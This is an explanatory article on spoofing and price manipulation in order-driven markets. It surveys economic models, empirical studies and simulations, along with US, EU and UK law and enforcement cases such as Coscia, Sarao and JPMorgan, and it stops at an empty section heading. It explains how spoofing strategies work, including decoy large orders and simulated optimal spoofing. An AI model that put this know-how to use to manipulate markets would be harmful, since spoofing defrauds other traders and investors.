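Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, calculated the best strategy for a seller who is willing to spoof but may be fined. They first used Nasdaq records from October 2017 to measure how trading varied with the imbalance, I, at the best prices. They called the book buy-heavy when I was above 1/3. In Intel shares, market orders to buy arrived about once every 4 seconds when the book was buy-heavy and once every 20 seconds when it was roughly balanced. The orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, averaging 414 shares instead of 904, but the quantity bought per second was still about 2.4 times as large.

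This pattern did not hold for Amazon, Google and Baidu, which had the shortest queues in the sample. Buy orders for these shares arrived fastest when the book leaned towards sellers.

The researchers then simulated the sale of 9,000 shares within five minutes, using the Intel estimates and a starting price of about $100. The seller could use market orders, limit orders at the best ask, and false buy orders at the best bid. Each second of spoofing incurred an expected fine, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table gives averages over 10,000 runs, scaled to the 300-share lots in the researchers' main example.

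| Expected fine per second of spoofing | Lots sold by market order | Lots sold by limit order | Lots bought by accident | Extra revenue, before any fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | 24.1 | 5.9 | 0 | none |
| $8.10 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 4.5 | $2,121 |
| Nothing | 15.3 | 24.3 | 9.6 | $3,639 |

The seller never spoofs when the fine is $12 a second. Over five minutes, that fine would total $3,600, almost exactly what unpunished spoofing earns. If the authorities caught only one such episode in a thousand, they would have to fine the seller about $3.6 million for that episode to deter spoofing equally well.

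Only about 2% of the $3,639 comes from saving on spreads and fees. The rest comes from the price, which drifts upward while the book is buy-heavy. With no fine, the price ends up about 52 cents higher on average than it would have without spoofing. Accidental purchases caused a loss in the example above, but in this model they add to the profit because the upward drift usually gives the seller time to resell the shares at a better price. The seller stops spoofing near the deadline, when there might not be enough time to resell.

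These profits are probably close to an upper limit. Cartea and colleagues assume that traders react to a false imbalance exactly as they react to a real one. In the Nasdaq records, a buy-heavy book and a burst of buying may both have come from genuine demand for the share, which a spoofer cannot create. The other traders in the model also keep trusting the book through five minutes of almost continuous spoofing. Cartea and colleagues describe the case with no fine as extreme.

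*On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* derives conditions on the depth of the order book under which a false order cannot be profitable.

### What happens when everyone expects spoofing

Williams and Skrzypacz (2021), in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, showed that spoofing can survive even when the market maker knows exactly how common it is. They adapted the model of Glosten and Milgrom, in which a market maker sets prices without knowing who is informed, to let traders cancel orders.

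In a simple model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A fraction α of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A trader who simply buys pays α, because that is the asset's average value given that somebody wants to buy it.

A spoofer who wants to buy places a sell order first, cancels it, and then buys. The market maker sees a cancelled sale followed by a purchase, which could also have come from two unconnected honest traders. One of them changed their mind about selling, and the other wanted to buy. Their orders point in opposite directions, so together they reveal nothing about the asset, and its expected value is 0. The market maker weighs the two possibilities and charges

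price = α × s / (s + h),

where s is the fraction of traders who spoof and h reflects how often honest traders produce the same sequence. In full, h = c(1 − m)(1 − α²)/2. Here c is the chance that an honest trader cancels, and m is the fraction of traders who get two turns in a row and so could spoof if they wanted to.

Suppose half of all traders are informed, a fifth of traders could spoof, and honest traders cancel half of their orders. Then h is 0.15, and buying directly costs 0.50.

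| Traders who spoof | Price after a spoof | Gain over buying directly |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.21 |

As more traders spoof, the market maker gives less weight to cancelled orders, so each spoof earns less. If the expected penalty is 0.25, spoofing stops spreading once 15% of traders do it, because one more spoofer would earn less than the penalty.

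Spoofing is profitable only if honest traders also cancel orders. If they never cancelled, h would be zero, the market maker would recognise every spoof, and the gain would disappear. If they cancelled a quarter of their orders instead of half, the fraction of spoofers in this example would fall from 15% to 7.5%. Williams and Skrzypacz point out that high-frequency market makers therefore make spoofing more attractive because they cancel so often, even though they aren't manipulating anything themselves.

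In the model, spoofing is most common when many traders, but not nearly all, are informed. When few are informed, the market maker barely changes the price in response to any order, so a false one achieves little. When nearly all are informed, honest orders almost always go in the same direction, so a cancelled sell order followed by a purchase looks suspicious. With the same penalty as before, the fraction of spoofers is about 4% when 30% of traders are informed, 18% when 70% are, and 10% when 90% are. More informed traders mean wider spreads and a larger price impact, so the model predicts that spoofing will be most common in markets of intermediate liquidity, where trading is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

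The model simplifies spoofing considerably. It has no order book, and the spoofer cancels before making the real trade, whereas actual spoofers often cancel afterwards. But the argument requires only that honest traders sometimes cancel orders that carry information, and this is common in real markets. Warning traders about spoofing is therefore unlikely to eliminate it, so regulators have a reason to punish it as well.

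### Evidence from the Korea Exchange

Direct evidence of spoofing is rare because public order data don't identify traders. In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used the Korea Exchange's complete record of orders and trades, including codes for individual accounts. They looked for orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look unbalanced. According to Cartea and colleagues, the study's definition required a spoofing order to be at least six ticks from the market price and at least twice the average size of the previous day's orders.

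An order priced far from the market could still mislead people by adding to the apparent demand, because the exchange's disclosure rule at the time left out price information that would have shown how unlikely some orders were to trade.

About half of the spoofing orders accompanied day trading, in which a trader buys and sells the same share within a day. The spoofers made substantial extra profits. They favoured the shares of smaller companies whose managers disclosed less, and shares with low prices and high volatility.

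The exchange later changed its disclosure rule, and the number of spoofing orders fell drastically, which is the study's most persuasive evidence. An order's size and distance from the market price can't prove what the trader intended, and some of these orders may have been honest attempts to buy after a large price drop. But honest bargain hunters would have had little reason to stop placing them when the display changed. The decline suggests that many of the orders were placed mainly for other traders to see, and that an exchange can reduce spoofing by changing what it displays.

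Y.-Y. Wang found that spoofing in Taiwan's futures market was more likely when trading volume and volatility were high, which is less consistent with the preference for small companies found in Korea. Spreads and volatility tended to rise after spoofing, though the study did not establish that spoofing was the cause.

### Testing spoofers in simulated markets

A simulation allows a cleaner comparison of the same market with and without a spoofer. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulated a market with one asset and either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some traders ignored the order book and set prices from their own estimates of the asset's value, plus a random margin. Others also read the book. They used recent filled and unfilled orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price would trade, then chose the price with the highest expected profit.

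The spoofer followed a fixed rule written by the researchers. It kept a buy order for 200 units just behind the best bid, in markets where the average depth on each side was 12 or 30 units. Book-readers saw the large unfilled demand, concluded that low bids would fail, and bid higher. The researchers let the spoofer react instantly, so its false order never traded.

In every market with book-readers, prices rose after the spoofer arrived, and they rose more in the markets with 28 traders. The effect kept growing where book-readers were the majority, because their higher bids seemed to confirm one another's forecasts, but it faded where they were the minority. Spoofing had no effect in two of the nine settings with 28 traders, where nobody chose to read the book even before the spoofer arrived.

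Spoofing added little profit. Wang and Wellman had the spoofer buy below the asset's long-run average value, wait, and sell above it. Spoofing raised this strategy's average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 (about 2%) in the 28-trader markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 (about 9%) in the 65-trader markets. The spoofer faced no fine and no risk of an accidental purchase, so a real spoofer using the same strategy would have earned less. But the strategy was simple, and a better-chosen selling price could earn more.

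The researchers next let the ordinary traders reconsider whether to read the book, now that a spoofer was present. Fewer generally did, but in most of the markets some traders still read the book, because the genuine orders in it were informative even when mixed with false ones. Markets with book-readers also generally produced larger total gains from trade than those without, whether or not there was a spoofer. Closing the book to stop spoofing would therefore have made traders worse off in most of these simulations.

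### Which markets are most vulnerable?

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues extended this simulation to test how liquidity affects spoofing. They used 24 ordinary traders, half of whom read the order book, and added a market maker. They created nine levels of liquidity by changing the market maker's spread and the gaps between its orders, and averaged their results over 40,000 runs. They compared the earlier spoofer, which sold at a very low price, with one whose selling price they had optimised for each market and another that set its price by reinforcement learning.

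All three spoofers made money at every level of liquidity, but the two improved ones earned far more and moved prices much further in thin markets than in liquid ones. Liquid markets were better protected because the market maker kept many genuine sell orders close to the asset's value, which gave book-readers less reason to raise their bids. If the price rose anyway, the market maker's offers usually traded before the spoofer's, so the spoofer had to sell at a lower price. The optimised spoofer sold often at a small markup in the most liquid markets, and less often at a larger markup in thinner ones.

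Speed also helped the spoofer. A slow spoofer took longer to replace its false orders, and more of those orders traded by accident, especially in less liquid markets. The fast spoofer earned 34.5% more than the slow one in the most liquid market but only 12.6% more in the least liquid, where it relied less on making many sales.

Gu and colleagues found that the thinnest markets were among the most vulnerable to spoofing, whereas Williams and Skrzypacz predict the most spoofing at intermediate liquidity. These results are compatible because Gu and colleagues measured how much one spoofer could earn from traders who never grew suspicious of cancelled orders, while Williams and Skrzypacz asked how many traders would choose to spoof when the market maker was suspicious and there was a penalty. A thin market can offer the largest profit per spoof and still attract fewer spoofers than a moderately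 liquid one, because they would stand out.

Actual cases give some support to both. Williams and Skrzypacz cite Aggarwal and Wu (2006), who found that most of the manipulation cases brought by the SEC involved small, illiquid markets, but that among these markets, manipulation was more likely in the more liquid ones. The cases covered all kinds of manipulation, so they are only indirect evidence about spoofing.

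### Does spoofing harm only fast traders?

A spoof order may last only seconds, so high-frequency firms are the traders most likely to react to it. When the FCA fined the trader Michael Coscia for layering in 2013, it said his profits had come mainly at the expense of high-frequency and other automated traders. Some people might conclude that spoofing is a contest between professionals and does not harm the public.

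The simulations suggest that reading the order book, rather than speed, determines which ordinary traders lose to a spoofer. Wang and Wellman compared traders who read the book with traders who didn't, and both groups acted equally often. When the spoofer arrived, the book-readers lost money and the others gained, mostly by selling to book-readers who were now bidding too much. The losses were larger than the gains, so ordinary traders as a whole were worse off. Gu and colleagues found the same division, except that the spoofer that sold at the lowest prices often left even the book-readers better off, because they could buy from it.

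Slow investors often read the order book through their brokers' software. A pension fund might take all day to buy 100,000 shares, but its execution program may check the imbalance between buy and sell orders before each small order. If a false buy order makes a price rise look likely, the program may stop waiting and pay the spread, in which case the fund loses in the same way as a high-frequency firm.

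Investors who ignore the order book can also lose, because spoofing makes market makers less certain what an asset is worth and leads them to widen their spreads. In a numerical example from Williams and Skrzypacz, spoofing widens the gap between the average buying and selling prices by about 10%, from 1.08 to 1.19. The simulations leave this effect out, because Wang and Wellman's had no market maker and the one in Gu and colleagues' markets followed a fixed rule that took no account of spoofing. The simulated gains of traders who ignored the book are therefore probably overstated.

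Evidence from real markets also suggests that spoofing does wider harm. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) used order data that identified individual users to study the effects of SEC announcements of legal action, which reduced spoofing for reasons unrelated to current trading. The results indicate that spoofing raises volatility and trading costs and makes prices less accurate. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of markets with more and less spoofing, but only if the announcements did not change trading in other ways.

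Fox, Glosten and Guan (2022) also conclude in *Spoofing and its Regulation*, from the economics of trading, that spoofing is socially undesirable. High-frequency firms may well bear the largest direct losses, but small investors also pay the wider spreads that spoofing causes.

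## Where does the law separate hiding an order from faking one?

The law lets traders hide an order they want to trade, but not display one they have already decided to cancel. Both practices give other traders a mistaken idea of supply and demand. In an exchange's records, an honest order that its owner later cancelled looks much like a spoof. The law therefore depends heavily on the trader's intent, which courts usually have to infer from the pattern of orders.

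### The American ban on spoofing

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 amended the Commodity Exchange Act to ban spoofing on futures exchanges and swap platforms. The ban defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...", and knowingly violating it is a crime.

This wording worried honest traders, because a market maker expects to cancel most of its orders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, responded with guidance in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Spoofing requires an intent to cancel, so an accident, carelessness or even recklessness is not enough. Cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing either.

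The CFTC turned down three industry proposals to narrow the spoofing rule further. An energy company wanted to exempt any order that others could have traded against, however briefly. The Futures Industry Association wanted to exempt partly filled orders, and the Commodity Markets Council wanted the CFTC to require intent to mislead other traders and profit from doing so. Exempting every order that could trade would have excused nearly all spoofing, since almost any displayed order can trade while it stands. In the CFTC's view, a partial fill doesn't clear a trader who meant to cancel the whole order, and a trader can break the rule with a single order.

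The CFTC gave four examples of spoofing: overloading an exchange's quotation system, delaying other people's trades, creating a false appearance of depth, and creating artificial price movements. Overloading and delay are typical aims of quote stuffing, so the ban on spoofing can cover that too.

The spoofing ban is easier to enforce than the older laws because it doesn't require proof of intent to manipulate. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) calls manipulation extremely difficult to prove, often because prosecutors have to show that the defendant created prices that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand. This is especially hard when the effect on the price is brief or other trading obscures it. In a spoofing case, prosecutors don't have to show that the price moved.

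### Fraud charges for the same conduct

The 2010 spoofing ban does not cover ordinary share trading, so regulators and prosecutors in that market rely on general laws against fraud and manipulation. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits deception in buying and selling securities, and recklessness can be enough to violate the rule. One appeal court, quoted by the CFTC, described recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading buyers or sellers. Rule 10b-5 therefore requires less proof about the trader's state of mind than the spoofing ban does, but it also requires deception.

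Prosecutors can also charge securities or commodities fraud under section 1348 of the federal criminal code, which Congress modelled on the laws against mail and wire fraud. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), an appeal court's opinion on spoofing, lists what they must prove: a scheme to defraud, fraudulent intent, and a connection with a security or commodity. They don't have to prove a false statement, so misleading orders can be enough. Wire fraud itself is another possible charge, because orders travel electronically.

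Cancellations alone may not prove fraud. In *CP Stone Fort Holdings v. Doe(s)* (2016), a federal court in Illinois rejected a securities-fraud claim based on the theory that orders were never genuine if traders later cancelled them. Any willing trader could have matched those orders before they were cancelled.

### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the 2010 ban. For about ten weeks from August 2011, he traded futures with two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which he had commissioned from a programmer named Jeremiah Park.

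In one round of copper trading, Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, in the exchange's price units, which was slightly above the market. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, the last one tick below his offer. The apparent demand attracted a buyer for his five contracts. Next he bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Somebody sold him five contracts at 32750, and his program cancelled the large orders. Coscia earned one tick on five contracts in about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or tens of dollars a round.

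His small and large orders had very different chances of trading:

| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that other traders mostly used orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader his team examined from that period whose small and large orders had completely different rates. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the book for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

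Park testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act "like a decoy", and that he understood they were meant to make other traders' algorithms react. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as one of them began to fill, or once the small order had filled completely. When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had these safeguards, he said that was just how the program worked. He told the jury that the small orders carried less risk, and his lawyer argued that all his orders were real and that others could trade against them.

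The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the spoofing ban was unconstitutionally vague. American criminal laws must give people fair notice of what they prohibit and must not allow arbitrary enforcement. Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks, as if it were an established term, but Coscia argued that the industry had no agreed definition and that the words in parentheses after the term were only an example. There was also almost no record of what Congress had meant, and the CFTC had not defined the term by rule. The appeal court held that the words in parentheses were the definition, so traders did not need another one.

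Coscia's argument about arbitrary enforcement was stronger. High-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, he said, and nothing tangible distinguished his intentions from theirs. Ripple replied that a defendant whose own conduct clearly breaks a law can't challenge it on behalf of people in borderline cases. Even if Coscia could, prosecutors would have to convince a jury that a trader intended to cancel an order when placing it, which limits whom they can charge. How well that protects an honest trader depends on the evidence of intent. The evidence against Coscia was unusually direct because his programmer testified against him.

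Coscia also argued that his orders could not be fraudulent, because other traders could accept them and had done so thousands of times. The court answered that he had deceived people about the direction of the market, whether or not a particular order could trade. It upheld the conviction in August 2017.

### Comparing a spoof with lawful orders

Coscia compared his large orders with fill-or-kill and stop-loss orders, which exchanges openly allow. A fill-or-kill order is cancelled unless it trades in full immediately, and a stop-loss order to sell takes effect only if the price falls to a chosen level.

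| Order | What other traders normally see in the book | What its owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Iceberg | Part of the quantity | To trade all of it |
| Fully hidden | Nothing | To trade all of it |
| Fill-or-kill | Nothing, because it never waits | To trade all of it now |
| Stop-loss | Nothing until the price is reached | To trade if the price gets there |
| Spoof | The whole quantity | To cancel it before it trades |

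Ripple wrote that traders cancel lawful orders only because of something that happens after they place them, whereas spoofers never intend their orders to trade. Coscia's program also waited for certain events before it cancelled, but it withdrew its large orders when somebody started to trade with them. A fill-or-kill order, by contrast, lapses because nobody will trade the full quantity.

Iceberg orders conceal demand, as Coscia pointed out, but if a buyer wants 5,000 shares and displays 200, a seller who responds can sell at least those 200. A spoof exaggerates demand, and the spoofer tries to cancel the order before anyone can sell into it.

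### The European and British rules

Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024) defines manipulation more broadly, to include any order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It specifically mentions cancelled orders and algorithmic trading. The part of the definition covering misleading signals does not mention the trader's state of mind, but the parts about spreading false information and rigging benchmarks apply only to people who knew, or should have known, that the information was false. Traders have a defence if they can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that a national regulator has formally accepted.

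An annex to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) lists warning signs of manipulation for regulators and firms to consider. One is that a trader's orders change the visible order book and are removed before they trade. Under the annex, such signs don't necessarily amount to manipulation. A separate EU directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014), requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

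Britain kept Article 12 almost word for word when it left the EU, and British courts have found that they can't apply it to spoofing without considering intent. In 2020 the High Court judge Andrew Baker gave an example that the Upper Tribunal later relied on in *Lopez Gonzalez Sheth Urra v The FCA* (2025). Two people each offer shares at £10 and then withdraw the offer. One wanted to sell at that price but found no buyer, while the other never meant to sell and was trying to make the price fall. Both sent the market the same signal, but only the second person's was false.

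British regulators therefore have to prove that the trader did not intend to trade, but not that the trader understood the signal was false or set out to manipulate the market. For an ordinary spoof, this is close to the American rule. When the FCA seeks a fine or a ban, it has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, while an American prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

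### Conditional orders and probing orders

Some honest traders know when they place an order that they will probably cancel it. For example, a trader who needs 100 contracts might bid for 100 on each of two exchanges and cancel one order when the other fills. Neither order is a spoof, because the trader would accept a trade on either exchange. The Futures Industry Association told the CFTC that some traders enter a larger order than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and then cancel the rest. This is closer to spoofing, since they expect to cancel part of the order when they enter it. The CFTC protects good-faith cancellation of partly filled orders but did not specify how far an order can exceed what the trader needs.

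An order is harder to classify when the trader would accept a trade but also hopes the order will move the price. In the simulation by Cartea and colleagues, accidental purchases usually added to the spoofer's profit, so the spoofer had little reason to avoid them. Coscia's appeal did not settle how to classify such orders, because the court found that he had intended to cancel his large orders in every case. Read literally, the American ban might not cover a trader who is willing to have the order filled, even if the false impression it creates is useful to the trader.

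Other traders place orders to see how the market responds. Small orders placed to find hidden ones are not a problem, because the trader accepts any trade that results. The Upper Tribunal considered much larger orders when it reheard the FCA's case against three traders at the London arm of Mizuho, a Japanese bank. On 233 occasions in June and July 2016, the traders displayed at least 200 Italian government bond futures on one side of the order book while they had a smaller order on the other. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra, Lopez & Sheth v FCA* (2025) reports that virtually none of the large orders traded, compared with 95% of the small ones.

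Diego Urra and Poojan Sheth said they were looking for hidden demand. A client might split a large bond trade among several banks without telling any of them its full size. If another bank then had to hedge quickly, it might trade with Mizuho's large futures order at a price that suited Mizuho. If nobody did, Mizuho would learn that there was probably no such demand. Jorge Lopez said he was hedging ahead of business he expected from clients. All three said they had wanted the large orders to trade.

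The tribunal did not believe the traders. The large orders usually stayed in the book for only a few seconds, which gave another bank little time to respond. Some appeared after the underlying bond market had closed. Nobody had written down anything learned from the supposed probes. The traders often used icebergs for their small orders but never for their large ones, which suggests they wanted others to see the large orders and not the small ones. Their lawyers pointed to 34 large orders that had no small order opposite them. The tribunal agreed that these supported the traders' account but considered them too few to outweigh the other evidence.

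Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case* notes that the tribunal did not treat either strategy as illegitimate in principle. But probing is a good defence only if the trader would accept a trade. A trader who displays a large order only to watch the reaction, and will cancel it whatever happens, is spoofing under the American definition and sending a false signal under the British one.

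### Genuine trades made to move a price

A trader can also manipulate a price without cancelling any orders. In open-market manipulation, the trader makes real trades to move the price, often to profit from a position elsewhere.

In 2017 a British hedge fund run by Neil Phillips paid $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the exchange rate between the dollar and the South African rand reached a set level before the option expired, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal*. The level was 12.50 rand to the dollar, and the expiry date was 2 January 2018. On 26 December 2017, Phillips had a bank make currency trades that pushed the rate to 12.50. Legalbrief reports that jurors saw his messages to the trader who placed the orders, including "My aim is to trade thru 50".

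The jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud, the Second Circuit affirmed the judgment in *United States v. Phillips*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to The Full FX's *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, his main argument to the Supreme Court was that the United States had no right to try him for trades made abroad, so the refusal does little to clarify what intent the law requires. In *A Closer Look At Novel Jury Instruction In Forex Rigging Case*, Longyear, Siffert and Shemtob (2024) asked whether the trial judge had defined that intent correctly.

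In an earlier American case, in 2009, a federal court in Texas ruled for traders whom prosecutors had accused of manipulating the price of propane with misleading bids. The court held that the bids were not misleading, because the traders were willing and able to complete every purchase and did so when sellers accepted. If completing a trade always made it lawful, Phillips would have had a strong defence. Article 12 avoids this difficulty by also covering trades that secure an abnormal or artificial price, even if they send no false signal.

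The pension fund that buys 100,000 shares also knows it will move the price, but it splits its order to keep the effect small because a higher price makes its purchase more expensive. Phillips, by contrast, needed the rate to move for his option to pay out. This distinction is clear when a trader has written down the aim, as Phillips did, but much less clear when the trader also has an ordinary reason for the trade, such as hedging.

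### How much should cancellations prove?

Some people want courts to infer manipulation more readily from trading data. The 2020 High Court case concerned Burford Capital, a litigation-finance company whose share price had fallen after the investment firm Muddy Waters criticised it on Twitter. Professor Mitts, an expert witness in the case, argued that repeatedly placing and cancelling orders within a very short time was strong evidence of manipulative intent. Mitts reasoned that a short seller, who profits when a share falls, has no economic reason to place many sell orders above the best available offer.

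Andrew Baker rejected the general claim. An investor who wants to sell shares in a falling market may keep placing, cancelling and replacing orders to get the best price, and may want every one of them to trade. He thought Mitts's reasoning could at most support a narrower claim about short sellers whose orders were above the best offer.

The Futures Industry Association raised a similar concern about the American ban, telling the CFTC that without a requirement of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices would be objectively indistinguishable from prohibited ones. This is a reasonable objection to relying on cancellation counts, but it is weaker when investigators compare orders from the same trader. In Chicago, Coscia cancelled more than a thousand large orders for each one that traded, while letting a third of his small ones fill. A market maker revising its prices has no obvious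 reason to do that. An honest seller in Baker's example would also not need to keep cancelling large orders just after a small order on the other side had traded.

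## What has enforcement against spoofing achieved?

Britain's Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, imposed one of the first large fines for spoofing in 2011. It fined the Canadian firm Swift Trade £8 million for about a year of layering on the London Stock Exchange, starting in January 2007. The Upper Tribunal upheld the fine in 2013.

Most of the cases since then have been American, and in most of them the defendant settled or pleaded guilty.

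### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in west London. His program kept several large sell orders a little above the best price and moved them whenever the market moved, so they seldom traded. American authorities charged him in 2015, and the next year he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He agreed to give up $12.9 million in gains and to pay the CFTC a penalty of twice that. He also helped prosecutors with another case. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison, plus a year of home confinement.

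Sarao was spoofing on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. The CFTC said his false orders that afternoon were worth up to about $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all sell orders in the book. In its view, they contributed to the imbalance that led to the crash.

There are good reasons to doubt that Navinder Sarao caused the 2010 Flash Crash. He switched his spoofing program off at about 2:40 p.m. New York time, and the steepest part of the fall, more than 5% in under five minutes, began about a minute later. He had used similar tactics on other days without a crash. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention him and focused on an investment fund's program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) also thought his spoofing was an unlikely cause. His orders may still have driven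 away some buyers who did not return in time, making a weak market slightly weaker.

### From traders to their employers

American authorities next pursued the firms that employed spoofers. Two former traders at a New York firm admitted to spoofing in futures markets, according to the Department of Justice release *Two Traders Plead Guilty to $60 Million Commodities Fraud and Spoofing Conspiracy*. Their firm, the high-frequency trading company Tower Research, paid about $67 million to settle in 2019.

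The Canadian bank Scotiabank settled spoofing charges twice. In 2018 the CFTC fined it only $800,000 for spoofing in gold and silver futures, giving it credit for reporting the conduct itself. The CFTC later found that the bank had given investigators false information and that the spoofing had been far more extensive. In 2020 Scotiabank agreed to pay $127.4 million, part of it for unrelated failures in its swaps business. According to the CFTC's *FY2020 Annual Report Division of Enforcement*, the bank's compliance staff had substantial information about the spoofing and failed to stop it.

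A month later JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million, the largest amount the CFTC had ever obtained in any case. Its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious-metals and Treasury futures over eight years. The total consisted of $172 million in surrendered gains, $312 million in compensation for other traders' losses and a $436 million penalty. By these figures, other traders lost about $1.80 for every dollar the bank gained, but the parties negotiated the amounts, so they are only a rough measure of the harm.

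In 2022 a jury convicted two of the bank's traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, of spoofing, fraud and attempted price manipulation. Nowak had run the precious-metals desk. Former colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified against them. The jury rejected the charge that the desk had operated as a racketeering conspiracy, and fully acquitted a salesman who stood trial with them. The judge sentenced Smith to two years in prison and Nowak to a year and a day. In the CFTC's separate civil case, FastBull reported, Smith agreed to pay $200,000 and accept a three-year trading ban, and Nowak agreed to pay $150,000 and accept a six-month ban.

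The main legal defence in spoofing cases failed on appeal in 2022. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, formerly of Deutsche Bank, had argued that an order contains no false statement if anyone can trade with it. The Seventh Circuit, which had earlier upheld Coscia's conviction, rejected the argument. Prosecutors had charged the two men with wire fraud, which let them include trades from before the 2010 spoofing ban.

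### Cases that failed

Andre Flotron, a former precious-metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS, was the second person to stand trial in America over alleged spoofing, after Coscia. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review*, prosecutors said he had placed small iceberg orders opposite large, fully visible false ones. He had placed them by hand, so no program's design could reveal his purpose. A jury acquitted him in 2018, but the CFTC obtained a $100,000 fine and a one-year ban in a settlement. Kaufman and Unwala (2019), in *A Look Back on the CFTC's Robust Year in Enforcement*, suggest that the prosecution lacked direct evidence of his intent.

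Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had built trading software for Sarao, with conspiracy and with helping Sarao to spoof. Sarao testified for the prosecution. In 2019 the judge threw out the conspiracy charge. The jury could not agree on the other charges, with ten of the twelve jurors reportedly in favour of acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the case. They had struggled to show that Thakkar knew how Sarao would use the software.

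The most recent failure was a civil case that the CFTC filed in 2023, accusing the energy-trading firm Logista and its chief executive of spoofing. The defendants replied that no document supported the charge, that it rested mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures, and that their orders looked the same as other firms' orders in a fast-moving market. In December 2025, before a judge had ruled on those arguments, the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*. The agency's priorities had changed by then, so the dismissal doesn't prove that the evidence was weak.

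| Case | Alleged conduct and market | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift Trade, 2011 | Layering, London shares | £8 million | Tribunal upheld the fine |
| Sarao, 2016 | Layering, S&P 500 futures | $38.6 million, including gains | Guilty plea; four months in prison, a year at home |
| Flotron, 2018 | Spoofing by hand, precious-metals futures | $100,000 and a one-year ban | Acquittal; civil settlement |
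| Thakkar, 2019 | Software for Sarao's spoofing | None in the criminal case | Prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Tower Research, 2019 | Spoofing, share-index futures | $67 million | Settlement |
| Scotiabank, 2020 | Spoofing, gold and silver futures | $127.4 million, partly for other failures | Settlement |
| JPMorgan, 2020 | Spoofing, metals and Treasury futures | $920 million | Settlement |
| Smith and Nowak, 2022 | Spoofing, precious-metals futures | $350,000 between them in the civil case | Convictions; two years, and a year and a day |
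| Logista, 2025 | Spoofing, energy futures | None | CFTC dropped the case |

### The rise and fall in American cases

The CFTC brought about one spoofing case a year from 2013 to 2016, nine in 2017 and 15 in 2018, by Kaufman and Unwala's count. Figures for later years mostly combine spoofing with manipulation and false reporting. The CFTC says that it averaged five manipulation and spoofing cases a year between 2009 and 2016. The law firm BCLP compiled the totals since then in BCLP's *2024 CFTC Enforcement* (2024):

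| Fiscal year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, false reporting and spoofing cases | 26 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Five of the CFTC's cases in 2023 involved spoofing, and none did in 2024.

The jump in 2017 and 2018 probably reflects changes at the CFTC more than changes in traders' behaviour. The agency moved its market-surveillance staff into the enforcement division in 2017, then set up a task force on spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Annual Report on the Division of Enforcement* (2018), a programme that rewarded firms for reporting themselves and cooperating also led to charges, some against supervisors, that the agency might not otherwise have been able to bring. Eight of the 15 cases in 2018 came on a single day. Criminal prosecutors also became involved. In the three years to September 2020, the CFTC brought 46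 cases of all kinds, not only spoofing, alongside criminal ones, compared with 27 in the previous seven years.

The decline is harder to explain. Large fines may have persuaded banks to supervise their traders better. The CFTC was also busy with other work, bringing 59 fraud cases in 2023 and devoting much of its attention to lawsuits against failed or unregistered crypto businesses. The number of spoofing cases had already dropped by more than half in 2021, four years before the CFTC changed its policy.

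### The change of policy in 2025

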